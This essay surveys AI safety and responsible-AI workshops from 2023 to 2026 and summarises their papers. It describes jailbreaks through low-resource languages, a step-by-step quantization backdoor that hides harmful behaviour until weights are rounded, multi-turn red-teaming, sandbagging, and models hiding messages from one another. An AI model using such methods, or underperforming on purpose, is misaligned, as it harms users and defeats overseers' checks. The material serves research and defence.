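Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text and sent them to GPT-4. It gave usable help with the harmful goal 79 per cent of the time, which matched or beat the best jailbreaks then known. The attack succeeded much less often in languages with more digital text. The cause was that safety training had covered some languages far better than others, an inequality FATE researchers had long complained about. This gap had mainly hurt speakers of the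 poorly covered languages, but it now put all users at risk because anyone could exploit it with a free translation service.

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers from these comparisons, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that when the people comparing answers differ in ways the data don't record, standard methods combine their preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

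The Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B, by one point each, while A harms the other 40, who lose ten points each. A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, so the Borda count favours it, but its average value is (60 × 1 − 40 × 10) / 100 = −3.4, compared with zero for B. The researchers noted that raters who understood this would have a reason to misreport their preferences. They proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer to show disagreement among raters, and found that using these ranges made chatbots significantly harder to jailbreak.

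This paper uses a proof to answer part of the FATE question of whose values a system should serve. Hannah Rose Kirk and three colleagues approached the question through social theory. They compared "alignment" to an empty signifier, a term without a fixed meaning, and offered a framework for stating which behaviours matter to a project and who defined them. In another of these papers, Swanand Kadhe and colleagues found that a popular method for making a model forget unwanted training data can also make it less fair.

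### The 2024 edition and its panel

The second edition took place on 14 December 2024. Six of the twelve organizers had also run the first, and Choi, a speaker in 2023, was among the six new ones. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024), the organizers aimed to highlight new research directions and, now explicitly, to promote collaboration between communities, such as between safety and FATE researchers or between technical and policy researchers.

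Law and government featured more prominently in the five invited talks (SoLaR, 2024). Peter Henderson spoke on aligning machine learning with law, and Kirk on two randomized trials of the effects of advanced AI, which she described as running inside the UK government. Rida Qadri discussed AI and cultural diversity, Been Kim interpretability, and Zico Kolter robustness.

The organizers asked the panel whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing language models that resemble artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems with a broad, human-like range of abilities. The question concerned both communities, and the organizers called it timely because several leading laboratories had made AGI their explicit goal. Jakob Foerster, an organizer in 2023, moderated an hour-long discussion between Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune, according to SoLaR's *List of accepted papers*.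 Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had been warning publicly since 2023 that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Mitchell is an AI ethics researcher and the lead author of *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 proposal for documenting models that the organizers cited in their call. Clune works on open-ended AI, systems that keep generating new problems and solutions.

NeurIPS has a video of the panel, but nobody appears to have published a transcript or a summary. The three panelists' earlier work is a poor guide to what they disagreed about. Bengio and Mitchell, for example, could both have opposed the pursuit of AGI, he because of catastrophic risk and she because of harm to people now.

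### Whether the communities met

The speakers in both years came from several fields, and neither side had a clear majority in the programmes. The accepted papers also covered both sides, though the mix changed. The table gives a rough count of papers on three subjects, based on titles and, for 2023, abstracts.

| Subject | 2023 (60 papers) | 2024 (71 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Social bias, stereotypes and fairness | 10 | 8 |
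| Law, regulation and governance of AI | 3 | 6 |
| Models that deceive or hide what they can do | 2 | 5 |

The share of papers on bias fell from 17 to 11 per cent, and papers on deceptive models became more common. Two of the 2024 papers were about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Another was about models hiding messages to one another in ordinary text. With numbers this small, a few reviewers' decisions could account for the change, but the shift was toward the safety community's concerns. Of the six papers the organizers chose as spotlights in 2024, one was about fairness, and three others were about manipulation by models, jailbreaks through images, and attacks on methods that make models forget dangerous knowledge.

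The organizers' interests may have had some influence on which papers appeared. Alan Chan, an organizer in both years, co-wrote three of the 2023 papers, on cooperation between models, the dangers of downloadable models, and the evaluation consortium. Four of the 2024 organizers co-wrote a paper on moderating harmful requests. Organizers often present at their own workshops, and nothing suggests that these papers were accepted unfairly. But organizers also tend to publicize a workshop among their colleagues, so the papers it attracts partly reflect whom they know.

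The programmes don't record whether anyone changed their mind or started working with someone from the other community. The clearest opportunity was the poster session, which lasted an hour and a half in 2023 and two hours in 2024, when the second hour overlapped lunch. Kirk took part in both years. She presented the paper on alignment as an empty signifier in 2023, and in 2024 she gave an invited talk and co-wrote a paper on training models to respect diverse preferences. A better test would compare how often SoLaR's authors wrote with people from the other community before and after they attended. Roytburg and Miller's map of co-authorship provides a method, but they did not look at individual workshops.

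### The move to COLM

The third edition took place on 10 October 2025 at the Palais des Congrès in Montreal, as part of COLM. The organizers gave no reason on SoLaR (2025) for leaving NeurIPS. COLM suits the subject because it is devoted entirely to language models. It is also much smaller than NeurIPS, with just over a thousand researchers in 2025, so a workshop there competes with fewer others.

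SoLaR began taking papers for COLM in Montreal on 5 June 2025. If NeurIPS kept roughly to its 2023 timetable, it announced workshop decisions in early July, about a month later, so a rejection by NeurIPS probably doesn't explain the move.

SoLaR was one of the six NeurIPS safety workshops in the narrow count for 2024. It is missing from the 2025 list because it moved to a conference that the count leaves out, so at least one of the five lost places was a relocation.

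SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2025) kept the same topics and tracks, but the programme was shorter, with three invited talks, half as many as in 2023, and no panel. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the safety and ethics of AI agents in health care, a title that covers both communities. Golnoosh Farnadi's talk had no published title. David Duvenaud's talk, "Alignment is Not Enough", was about the danger that institutions and states would seek power once AGI exists.

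Duvenaud thinks research on this danger has barely begun. He told the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, in *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, that nobody has yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" in which AGI arrives and human interests survive it. His remedy, too, is to bring together people from different disciplines, and he was involved in a series of separate workshops on the subject, with one due alongside NeurIPS in December 2025.

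### Objections from the FATE side

At the same edition, Michelle Ding, Jo Kavishe, Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign made a very different argument in *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn’t responsible* (2025). They described a cycle in which companies announce high benchmark scores, researchers criticize the benchmarks, and new benchmarks follow. They objected that aligning a model to an abstract benchmark assumes a language model is the right tool for its users. They wanted evaluators to work with civil society groups and experts who know how people use models in a particular place, as some already do for voting information, journalism and legal analysis, but conceded that such evaluations might not scale or generalize.

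Duvenaud and the four CNTR researchers agreed that better-aligned models would not be enough, but they differed over what else was needed. Duvenaud was concerned with how institutions and states would use their power after AGI, while the CNTR researchers were concerned with how particular communities use existing models.

Two CNTR accounts of COLM as a whole deal more directly with the tension between work on present harms and work on future risks. In a talk there on whether language models are worth their harms, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic argued that progress on any one risk, whether immediate or existential, helps with the others, and urged people to be willing to change their minds. In CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), Ding replied that this wrongly treats the two sides as equals. Research on existential risk has billionaire funders and political support, she wrote, while US government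 cuts fall most heavily on the institutions that study present harms. She gave no figures comparing the two sides' funding, and mentioned a $500 million, five-year programme by ten philanthropic leaders that could narrow the gap. If she is right about the imbalance, giving both communities the same number of speakers does little to correct it.

CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025) describes a different COLM talk, on governing a world after AGI. The speaker asked people to raise a hand if they thought AI would not replace everything economically important. Only the CNTR researcher did, and the speaker replied that the talk probably wasn't for them. The researcher stayed. The account illustrates how people with different views can attend the same talk without much exchange between them. It doesn't identify the speaker or the session, so it is evidence about COLM and not necessarily about SoLaR.

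### A similar workshop at NeurIPS 2025

NeurIPS did host a similarly named workshop in 2025, the Workshop on Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM). It ran in Mexico City on 30 November from 1 p.m. to 8 p.m. Its fourteen organizers included Canyu Chen of Northwestern University and Yue Huang of the University of Notre Dame (ResponsibleFM, 2025). None of the fourteen had organized SoLaR in 2023 or 2024.

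The two workshops still had people in common. Choi, who helped organize SoLaR in 2024, was one of ResponsibleFM's four advisers. Yang and Bengio, who had each appeared at SoLaR, gave keynotes at ResponsibleFM. Another adviser, Dawn Song, had helped run both the ICLR workshop on socially responsible machine learning and the NeurIPS safety workshop in 2022. ResponsibleFM's title also resembles that of *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, the other NeurIPS workshop of 2022. ResponsibleFM's organizers did not present it as a continuation of SoLaR, and it has about as much in common with the older workshops as with SoLaR.

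Its stated aims are hard to distinguish from SoLaR's. The organizers promised an interdisciplinary forum on fairness, accountability, transparency and safety, and invited ethicists, policy-makers and affected communities. Their abstract in NeurIPS (2025) lists bias, misinformation, privacy violations and environmental damage among the risks. It does not mention AGI or loss of control, although Bengio's keynote covered the safety of the most advanced models.

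The papers chosen for talks were more technical than the workshop's aims suggest. The nine included work on an automated red-teaming agent, a way to detect false statements by systems that look up documents, and a benchmark of how well language models handle safety risks in scientific laboratories. Another paper argued for auditing AI services that bill customers for processing they can't see. None of the titles refers to social bias or law.

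ResponsibleFM's organizers also allowed much less time for review than SoLaR's. They set a 3 November deadline for papers of up to nine pages and promised decisions by 7 November, while SoLaR had allowed 25 days for five-page papers in 2024.

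## Safety, trust and alignment workshops at ICML and ICLR

The organizers of Next Generation of AI Safety, held at ICML in Vienna on 26 July 2024, started from the AI systems they expected to appear next and asked what could go wrong with each. By contrast, SoLaR's organizers defined their workshop by the communities they wanted to bring together.

### Next Generation of AI Safety

The nine organizers included Ian Kivlichan and Alex Beutel of OpenAI, Adina Williams of Meta and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University. On the workshop's site, ICML (2024), they argued that new systems would need new safety techniques in areas such as content moderation, training methods and synthetic data. They were concerned that safety tools would have to work in more settings as downloadable and customized models spread. They also accepted that safety can conflict with efficiency.

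They built the call around five trends in AI. According to the abstract published by ICML, these included:

- agents, which might have unintended effects, breach privacy or fall victim to attackers;
- multimodal systems, which handle images, audio and video as well as text, and might produce biased or misleading material;
- personalized chatbots, which might leak private data or keep users in echo chambers;
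- systems for law, medicine and mental health, where people might rely on AI too much and errors could be catastrophic.

Agents soon outgrew their place on this list, and by 2026 they had safety workshops of their own, such as Agents in the Wild.

The programme had four 45-minute invited talks, two half-hour sessions of talks on accepted papers and two hour-long poster sessions. One of the invited speakers was Joelle Pineau, who then led fundamental AI research at Meta (ICML, *Invited Talk*, 2024). ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* lists 76 papers. If the organizers split the posters evenly between the two sessions, a visitor could spend about a minute and a half on each.

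The organizers took submissions only from 22 to 30 May. NeurIPS closed its main call for papers on 22 May, so researchers could submit work they had just finished for NeurIPS. At least two of the workshop's 76 papers, both closely related to the organizers' concerns, appeared in the NeurIPS main programme that December.

Tong Mu and nine colleagues at OpenAI, including Kivlichan and Beutel, worked on how to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Developers usually do this with comparisons by human raters. Raters without precise instructions may reward excessive caution or a scolding tone, and a change of policy can mean paying for new comparisons. Mu and colleagues wrote the policy as short statements instead, such as "the answer refuses" or "the answer judges the user". A second language model graded each answer against every statement. The training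 reward was then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where each φ is the grader's verdict on one statement and each w is a weight that the researchers fitted on a small set of examples. To change the policy, a developer edits the statements and refits the weights.

The NeurIPS version of *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu and colleagues, reports that their method scored 97.1 for avoiding both unsafe answers and needless refusals, against 91.7 for training on human feedback. The researchers were testing their own company's method on the company's models. The method works only where developers can say in advance what a good answer looks like, and the trained model picks up any systematic error the grader makes.

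Kazuki Egashira and four co-authors studied the downloadable models that concerned the organizers. People who run such a model on their own computer often quantize it first, which means rounding the numbers inside it, its weights, so that it takes up less memory. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can use the rounding to hide harmful behaviour, in three steps:

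1. The attacker trains a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code.
2. The attacker works out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different value. If weights round to one decimal place, a weight of 0.31 can move anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35.
3. The attacker retrains the full model to behave well, keeping every weight within its limits.

Tests of the published model find nothing wrong, but the harmful behavior returns when a user rounds the weights. The attack also made models insert chosen content into their answers and refuse reasonable requests. A safety test of the full model is therefore weak evidence that the rounded copy, which many people use, is safe.

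At the *Vienna Alignment Workshop* on 21 July, a separate event just before ICML, 129 participants discussed interpretability, governance, tests for dangerous capabilities and the oversight of systems that people cannot fully check. These topics are closer to the older alignment tradition than to the product risks on the Next Generation list. According to *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), the eleven invited speakers included Stuart Russell and Jan Leike.

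ICML also had a workshop on alignment, Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment. Its organizers objected that current methods rest on "highly questionable assumptions" about people, such as that they choose rationally or all want much the same thing. They invited economists and psychologists as well as machine-learning researchers. The workshop's title qualifies it for the narrow count, which brings the 2024 total to at least three safety workshops at ICML and at least eleven across the three conferences.

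### Trust at ICLR in 2024

ICLR had met in Vienna eleven weeks earlier and held its two workshops on trust on the same day, 11 May. Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models covered deliberate attacks, while Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models focused more on ordinary failures. The two topics are hard to separate in practice, since a model that answers differently when a question is slightly reworded is unreliable for ordinary users and easier to attack.

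The only other workshop on Walcott-Bryant and colleagues' list close to this topic is Privacy Regulation and Protection in Machine Learning, which was held online. It covered privacy, one component of trust, and was not specifically about language models.

In 2025 ICML hosted a workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models. Its organizers asked how to recognize unreliable behaviour, such as hallucination (confident false statements) or answers that contradict one another, and how to measure a model's harmful capabilities and its effects on society. By then ICML also had separate workshops on three narrower topics: models that memorize private data, the effect of training data on trustworthiness, and unlearning, which means removing unwanted knowledge from a trained model.

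### Two ICLR workshops in 2025

ICLR doubled its workshop programme in 2025, when it was held in Singapore. Two of the workshops clearly belong in the narrow count, and both took place on Monday 28 April.

The organizers of Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications dealt with language models inside products. A product may have to protect its users' data, follow regulations and cope with unpredictable users, all at once. The organizers wrote that these complications give a model more ways to violate people's trust. Three of the seven worked at Adobe, a software company, and the rest at universities. ICLR's *Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications* (2025) lists eight topics:

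- measuring trustworthiness;
- truthfulness and reliability;
- explaining a model's answers;
- robustness;
- unlearning;
- fairness;
- guardrails and regulation;
- finding and correcting errors.

Three of the organizers, Micah Goldblum, Bang An and Himabindu Lakkaraju, had co-written papers at Next Generation of AI Safety nine months earlier. Egashira's team had also presented an attack on simple rounding methods there, and in Singapore the same team extended it to GGUF, a more complicated family of formats that popular programs use to run models on personal computers. Their new paper, *Mind the Gap*, was one of four in the first session of talks, according to ICLR's *Oral Presentations 1* (2025).

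Another talk covered *The Jailbreak Tax*, in which Kristina Nikolić and colleagues studied the neglected question of whether a model that has been tricked into answering still answers well. This is hard to check with dangerous questions, because few people can safely judge instructions for building a bomb. The researchers instead trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, applied known jailbreaks, and marked the answers. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92 per cent. Counts of successful jailbreaks can therefore overstate how much an attacker gains, at least for tasks that need careful reasoning. The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks, so it isn't a reliable defence.

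The eight papers chosen for talks cover fewer topics than the organizers' subtitle, "From Guardrails to Explainability to Regulation", suggests. Four are about attacks or defences, and one is about privacy for companies that run models on their own machines. The titles of the other three, including one on how models break words into pieces, have no obvious link to trust, and none of the eight titles mentions regulation or fairness. The posters are broader, and ICLR's *Poster Session 1* (2025) includes work on testing generative AI for discrimination and on identifying a model's owner.

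One talk was on paper number 121. Conference software usually numbers submissions in the order they arrive. If it did so here, the workshop received at least 121 submissions. ICLR workshop organizers expected 92 on average that year.

### What "bidirectional" adds

The fifteen organizers of the other workshop, Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment, argued that alignment is an ongoing process in which people and AI adapt to each other. They questioned the usual definition, in which people are a fixed target for the model to match, and argued that people change as they use AI.

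For example, a hospital might introduce a diagnostic chatbot. Adapting the AI to people could mean training it to state its uncertainty in the way doctors prefer. Adapting people to the AI could mean teaching doctors which of its answers to double-check and changing who signs off on a diagnosis. If the doctors then begin to ask different questions, the developers need to revise the model again. A chatbot that suits its users well at first could suit them badly a year later, even if its software hasn't changed.

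The two calls define the problem differently. A researcher at Building Trust could test a model for false statements or leaks and get a result that did not depend on any particular user. The Bidirectional organizers would consider such a test incomplete, because they wanted ways to evaluate alignment in real time and adjust it as values and circumstances changed. They invited researchers in human-computer interaction and social science as well as AI, while the Building Trust organizers wanted to connect academic researchers with people who build products.

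Most of the methods in the abstract for ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* workshop (2025) concern the AI's side of alignment. The organizers named reinforcement learning, interactive learning, multi-task learning and adjustments after a model's main training. They gave much less detail on how people should adapt, apart from keeping people involved in training and studying the effects on society. That emphasis suits a machine-learning conference, but it leaves the human side, the new part of the idea, underdeveloped. Some of the work on that side happened at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where the organizers also ran a discussion group in 2025.

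A harder problem with mutual adaptation is that an AI system that can change what people want can do well by making them easier to please. Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and three colleagues, who had a paper at Next Generation of AI Safety in 2024, examined this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Most alignment methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, but their mathematical model lets preferences change over time, partly because of what the AI does. This raises the question of which preferences should count. If a video service turns someone who likes documentaries into someone who prefers short clips, it has served the person's new preferences well and the old ones badly.

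Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment when preferences change. Each either allowed the AI to influence people in ways they might not want or made it too cautious to be useful. People will adapt to AI whether or not researchers plan for it, so this result does not show that bidirectional alignment is a mistake. But mutual adaptation can't be the measure of success without a standard for which changes in people are acceptable, and the organizers' framework doesn't settle that.

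A third workshop in Singapore, Human-AI Coevolution, covered similar topics. It was scheduled for 27 April and focused on long-term interaction between people and AI and its effects on institutions. Its list of subjects began with "Human-AI Interaction and Alignment" (ICLR, 2025). A paper on how office workers adjust to an AI assistant would have suited either workshop.

### Representational alignment

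ICLR's yearly workshop on representational alignment is about how similar the internal representations of two systems are, such as those of a neural network and a human brain, so it does not belong with the other workshops in this section.

In a typical study, researchers show both systems the same hundred pictures and record each one's internal responses. Because a brain scan can't be compared directly with a list of numbers from a network, they calculate, within each system, how similar the responses to each pair of pictures are. If both systems respond to a cat much as they do to a dog, but differently to a lorry, they organize those pictures in similar ways. The more closely the two patterns of similarity match, the more aligned the systems are in this sense.

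Representational alignment between two systems doesn't show whether either one acts as people intend. Two copies of a model that helps anyone build a weapon have perfect representational alignment. A model could also follow its users' wishes faithfully even if its internal workings were nothing like a brain's. The research might eventually help with safety, for instance if models that organize concepts as people do turn out to be easier to understand or correct, but the workshop's subject doesn't depend on that hypothesis.

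### Technical AI Governance

ICML's Workshop on Technical AI Governance, held in Vancouver on 19 July 2025, addressed problems that governments already had. Laws may require companies to monitor their models or submit to audits, but regulators often lack the tools to check compliance. Lisa Soder, one of the eight organizers, works for the European think tank interface. The think tank's *technical infrastructure for ai oversight* presents the workshop's policy questions as engineering ones: how to monitor what models can do, let outsiders audit them reliably, detect problematic training data, and build systems that can halt dangerous AI activities.

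The organizers had a technical specialist and a policy specialist review each submission, whereas SoLaR had two tracks with separate reviewers. This made the task difficult for authors, who had to satisfy one reviewer who would check their experiments and another who would ask whether a government could use the work. According to ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025), the programme had five contributed talks and 22 other papers. According to TAIG @ ICML's *Technical AI Governance @ICML 2025* (2025), 225 people went to the evening social. Anyone interested could register for it, so the figure is only a loose guide to attendance at the workshop.

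The workshop returned on 10 July 2026, at ICML in Seoul. ICML's website lists Soder and Kevin Wei, who had presented a paper in Vancouver, as organizers. The organizers explained in ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research* that they were holding a second edition because interest was growing but the field still had no "consistent, dedicated venue".

Some of the clearest examples of the field's work come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to restrict the training of advanced AI. Six papers by members of its governance team were at the 2026 workshop, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes each one. Most examine how a country that signed such an agreement could check that its rivals were complying.

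Naci Cankaya's paper, which won the best-paper award, describes a way to check what a data centre is running. An inspector could rerun some of the operator's declared inputs on a separate machine and see whether the outputs match. But because chips round their arithmetic, the same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated. If the inspector accepts approximate matches, the operator could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya found that most of the variation comes from how the operator has set up its hardware and software. If inspectors record that set-up, they can reproduce the outputs exactly, even on different hardware. The check covers only the work an operator declares, so inspectors would still need a way to find undeclared chips.

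Two of the other papers address parts of that gap:

- Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a program that detects whether a chip is training a model from signs such as its memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it.
- Cankaya and four other researchers proposed tapping every cable into a data centre and sending out a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. An inspector could later ask the operator to send the same data again and see whether the codes agree, without ever seeing the data.

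Aaron Scher instead considered restricting research into better algorithms, and assessed more than twenty ways to verify compliance, from reviews of training code to international search warrants. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which needs no new technology, was the easiest to introduce. Peter Barnett warned in another of the papers that governments could lose the ability to impose any of these restrictions if they wait, because chips will spread and developers may release models that can automate AI research.

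Regulators often single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, and the highest threshold in current rules is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Many existing proposals assume that regulators can find the large clusters of chips needed for this training. In the sixth paper, Rahman tested that assumption by simulating training spread over many small clusters linked by the internet, each too small to trigger monitoring. He found that a developer could pass the threshold this way with less than $4 billion of hardware. That cost would deter most developers, but not a government or company determined to build such a model. MIRI concludes that rules based on computation also need chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered hardware. Rahman's estimate comes from a simulation based on published experiments, so it depends on how well those results carry over to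 much larger training runs.

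## Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI at NeurIPS 2024

On Sunday 15 December 2024, two of the six NeurIPS workshops in the narrow count opened at 9 a.m. in the same Vancouver convention centre. Red Teaming GenAI was in a meeting room in the west building, and Safe Generative AI was in an exhibition hall in the east building. Red Teaming GenAI's organizers focused on probing generative models as an attacker would, while Safe Generative AI's organizers welcomed work on almost any safety concern about these models.

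### What adversaries can teach

Red Teaming GenAI's full title ended with the question "What Can We Learn from Adversaries?" Its eight organizers included Valeriia Cherepanova, James Zou and Bo Li, who had also helped run the 2022 workshop on trustworthy machine learning. In the workshop's abstract (NeurIPS, *Red Teaming GenAI*, 2024), the organizers asked how developers can find a new system's risks before it harms anyone. They proposed that researchers attack the system first, record what fails and use the failures to improve it. They were interested in security holes, harmful or discriminatory output, privacy breaches and copyright violations.

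The organizers particularly emphasized quantitative evaluation because benchmarks become less useful over time. Developers tune their models to a well-known test until a good score no longer means much, while attackers move on to methods the test doesn't cover. The organizers therefore wanted benchmarks that researchers update as they find new attacks.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model ends up answering. It depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 20 tries at each request will succeed with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Two teams that allow different numbers of tries can therefore correctly report very different rates for the same model.

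Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing that same month for people from universities, government and industry. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* concludes that evaluation methods have not kept pace with the systems they are meant to assess. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) makes a more basic criticism, that companies and regulators were relying on red teaming while it remained unclear what the term covered, what part it could play in regulation, and how it related to the older practice of the same name, in which a team plays the enemy to test an organization's defences.

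Hoda Heidari, one of Feffer's co-authors, spoke about these questions at a different NeurIPS 2024 workshop, the third edition of New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning. Red teaming could plausibly belong there, since many of its methods come from research on adversarial robustness.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Research on adversarial robustness has mostly dealt with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Take a classifier f and an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker looks for a small change δ to the image such that

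f(x + δ) ≠ y, with the size of δ no greater than ε

where ε is a limit that the researchers fix in advance, usually small enough that a person would not notice the change. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers usually estimate it by running the strongest attacks they know. The estimate can be too high, because a better attack might exist.

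Neither part of this definition applies easily to a chatbot. A request has no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to judge whether the reply is harmful. There is also no obvious ε, because an attacker can write a page of text if a sentence doesn't work. Valentyn Boreiko and four colleagues tried to set a comparable limit in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, one of the workshop's six contributed talks. They gave every attack the same budget, which limited how far its text could stray from ordinary writing and how much computation it could use. Attacks on safety-trained models succeeded less often under this budget than earlier work had reported.

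Microsoft's red team also expanded from classifiers to generative models. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), also presented as a poster at the workshop, Microsoft set up the team in 2018. At first it looked mainly for traditional security flaws and for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model misreads it, but it widened its work as models gained new abilities.

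One lesson from Bullwinkel and colleagues is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, which fits poorly with the organizers' emphasis on measurement. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a person examining a particular product may find a harm that no benchmark includes. That harm can later be added to a benchmark. But a workshop that judges red teaming by its numbers would undervalue the first discovery, which is often a single case.

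### Two results from Red Teaming GenAI

NeurIPS lists 38 papers for the workshop. In one, Rylan Schaeffer and 15 colleagues tested whether images designed to attack one vision-language model also work on others. These models take images and text and reply in text. Earlier research had found that an altered image that fools one classifier often fools others, so an attacker can practise on a model they own and then attack one they can't inspect. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 downloadable vision-language models. Images designed to make one model answer harmful requests worked on that model but had little or no effect on the rest, unless the models were nearly identical, such as two versions saved at different points in the same training run.

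The title, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, is suitably careful, because the researchers tried one broad family of attacks and their failure doesn't prove that no image transfers. The result still gives defenders reason to think that downloadable models are less useful for attacking closed ones than research on classifiers had implied. Negative results like this are hard to publish at a main conference, but the workshop's organizers gave this paper a talk.

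Nathaniel Li and eight colleagues studied whether defences that do well in automated tests also hold up against people. Developers had tested the defences by sending each harmful request in a single message, and reported attack success rates below 10 per cent. Li and colleagues hired experienced human red teamers, who could converse over several turns and got harmful answers to more than 70 per cent of requests on a standard benchmark.

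These figures don't isolate the cause, since the human testers differed from the automated ones in skill and persistence as well as in the number of messages, but the low published rates were still a poor guide to what a determined user could do. Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) wrote another of the workshop's papers, *Attack Atlas*, for people who have to secure real products, arguing that these people had little practical guidance. They examined strategies for attack and defence and offered a framework for analysing single-turn attacks, the kind that the defences in Li's study mostly withstood. Anyone using the framework would need something else for long conversations.

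Both results date from 2024, and the models and defences have changed since. The weakness in single-message testing still applies to any safety score obtained that way, whatever the model.

### The premise of Safe Generative AI

Safe Generative AI's eight organizers included Dianbo Liu, Yilun Du and Yoshua Bengio. On the workshop's website, they started from a belief they attributed to many AI researchers, that advanced AI could put human society at risk, especially if it becomes smarter than people (Safe Generative AI Workshop, 2024). They argued that generative models had been the main force behind advanced AI in the previous two years, so researchers should examine these models' safety in basic research, scientific discovery and commercial products.

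The argument has a gap. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI is dangerous and that generative models are the most likely route to it. The obvious topics would then be whether people could keep control of such a system and how they would know if it was deceiving them. Safe Generative AI's *Call for Papers* (2024) has neither on its list of ten:

1. output that is harmful or biased;
2. attacks by adversaries;
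3. threats to privacy and security;
4. unfair treatment of groups in what models generate;
5. the ethics of deployment;
6. weak performance in situations unlike the training data;
7. overconfidence in what models produce;
8. how robust and reliable the models themselves are;
9. safe exploration, for example in scientific discovery;
10. evaluation.

Most of these are faults in existing products, and several are established FATE subjects. The organizers did say that the list was not exhaustive.

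Safe exploration is the topic closest to the older safety literature. It is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where it means letting a system try unfamiliar actions without causing damage as it learns. In science, a generative model might propose new molecules for a laboratory to make. A model that proposes only variations on known molecules will discover little, but one that searches freely may suggest something toxic or explosive. The organizers gave science as an example without explaining the problem, and few papers addressed it. The closest include one on safely controlling physical systems, co-written by Tailin Wu, another of the organizers. No accepted paper's title mentions the safety of AI-designed experiments.

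The invited speakers were closer to the workshop's premise. Bengio opened the day with 40 minutes of remarks, despite the rule against talks by organizers. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, spoke next, followed by Chelsea Finn and Dawn Song. After lunch, nine accepted papers had ten-minute talks. Three were about guardrails, the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, two were about hateful or toxic language, and one proposed a way to make AI agents more honest.

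The posters had a similar balance. *Safe Generative AI* lists about 170 papers, more than four times as many as Red Teaming GenAI. Fewer than ten titles clearly concern models that deceive people, collude with one another, pursue goals of their own or improve other AI systems. At least a dozen concern unlearning, which is not on the list of ten topics.

### Two results from Safe Generative AI

One of the nine talks was on *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually to adapt it to a task. Companies that release downloadable models first train them to avoid abusive language. The researchers asked how much of this effect remains when someone else fine-tunes the model for an innocent purpose.

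They ran three experiments on models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. First they confirmed that the developers' own training reduced toxic output. They then fine-tuned the developers' models slightly on ordinary data, not designed to cause harm, and found that this could change the toxicity rate significantly. Last, they tested versions that members of the public had fine-tuned and shared online, and found that toxicity rates differed from those of the original models in ways that were hard to predict. A developer's safety test is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an adapted copy, even when the person who adapted it had no bad intentions. Egashira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at ICML about models that an attacker had deliberately prepared.

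Hongfu Liu and four colleagues studied a problem close to the seventh topic, overconfidence. A guard model is a language model that decides whether messages are harmful. It also assigns a confidence to each decision, so a company can send doubtful cases to a human moderator. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the messages flagged with 90 per cent confidence are harmful. If a guard model flags 100 messages with 95 per cent confidence and only 70 are harmful, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points, and the 30 mistakes will probably never reach a moderator.

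Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve sets of messages. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was markedly worse on messages that contained jailbreaks. Their reliability also varied depending on which chatbot had written the answer they were judging. Simple corrections to the confidence scores helped. The jailbreak finding matters most in practice, because a moderator who sees only low-confidence cases could miss messages written to get past the filter.

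### The two calls side by side

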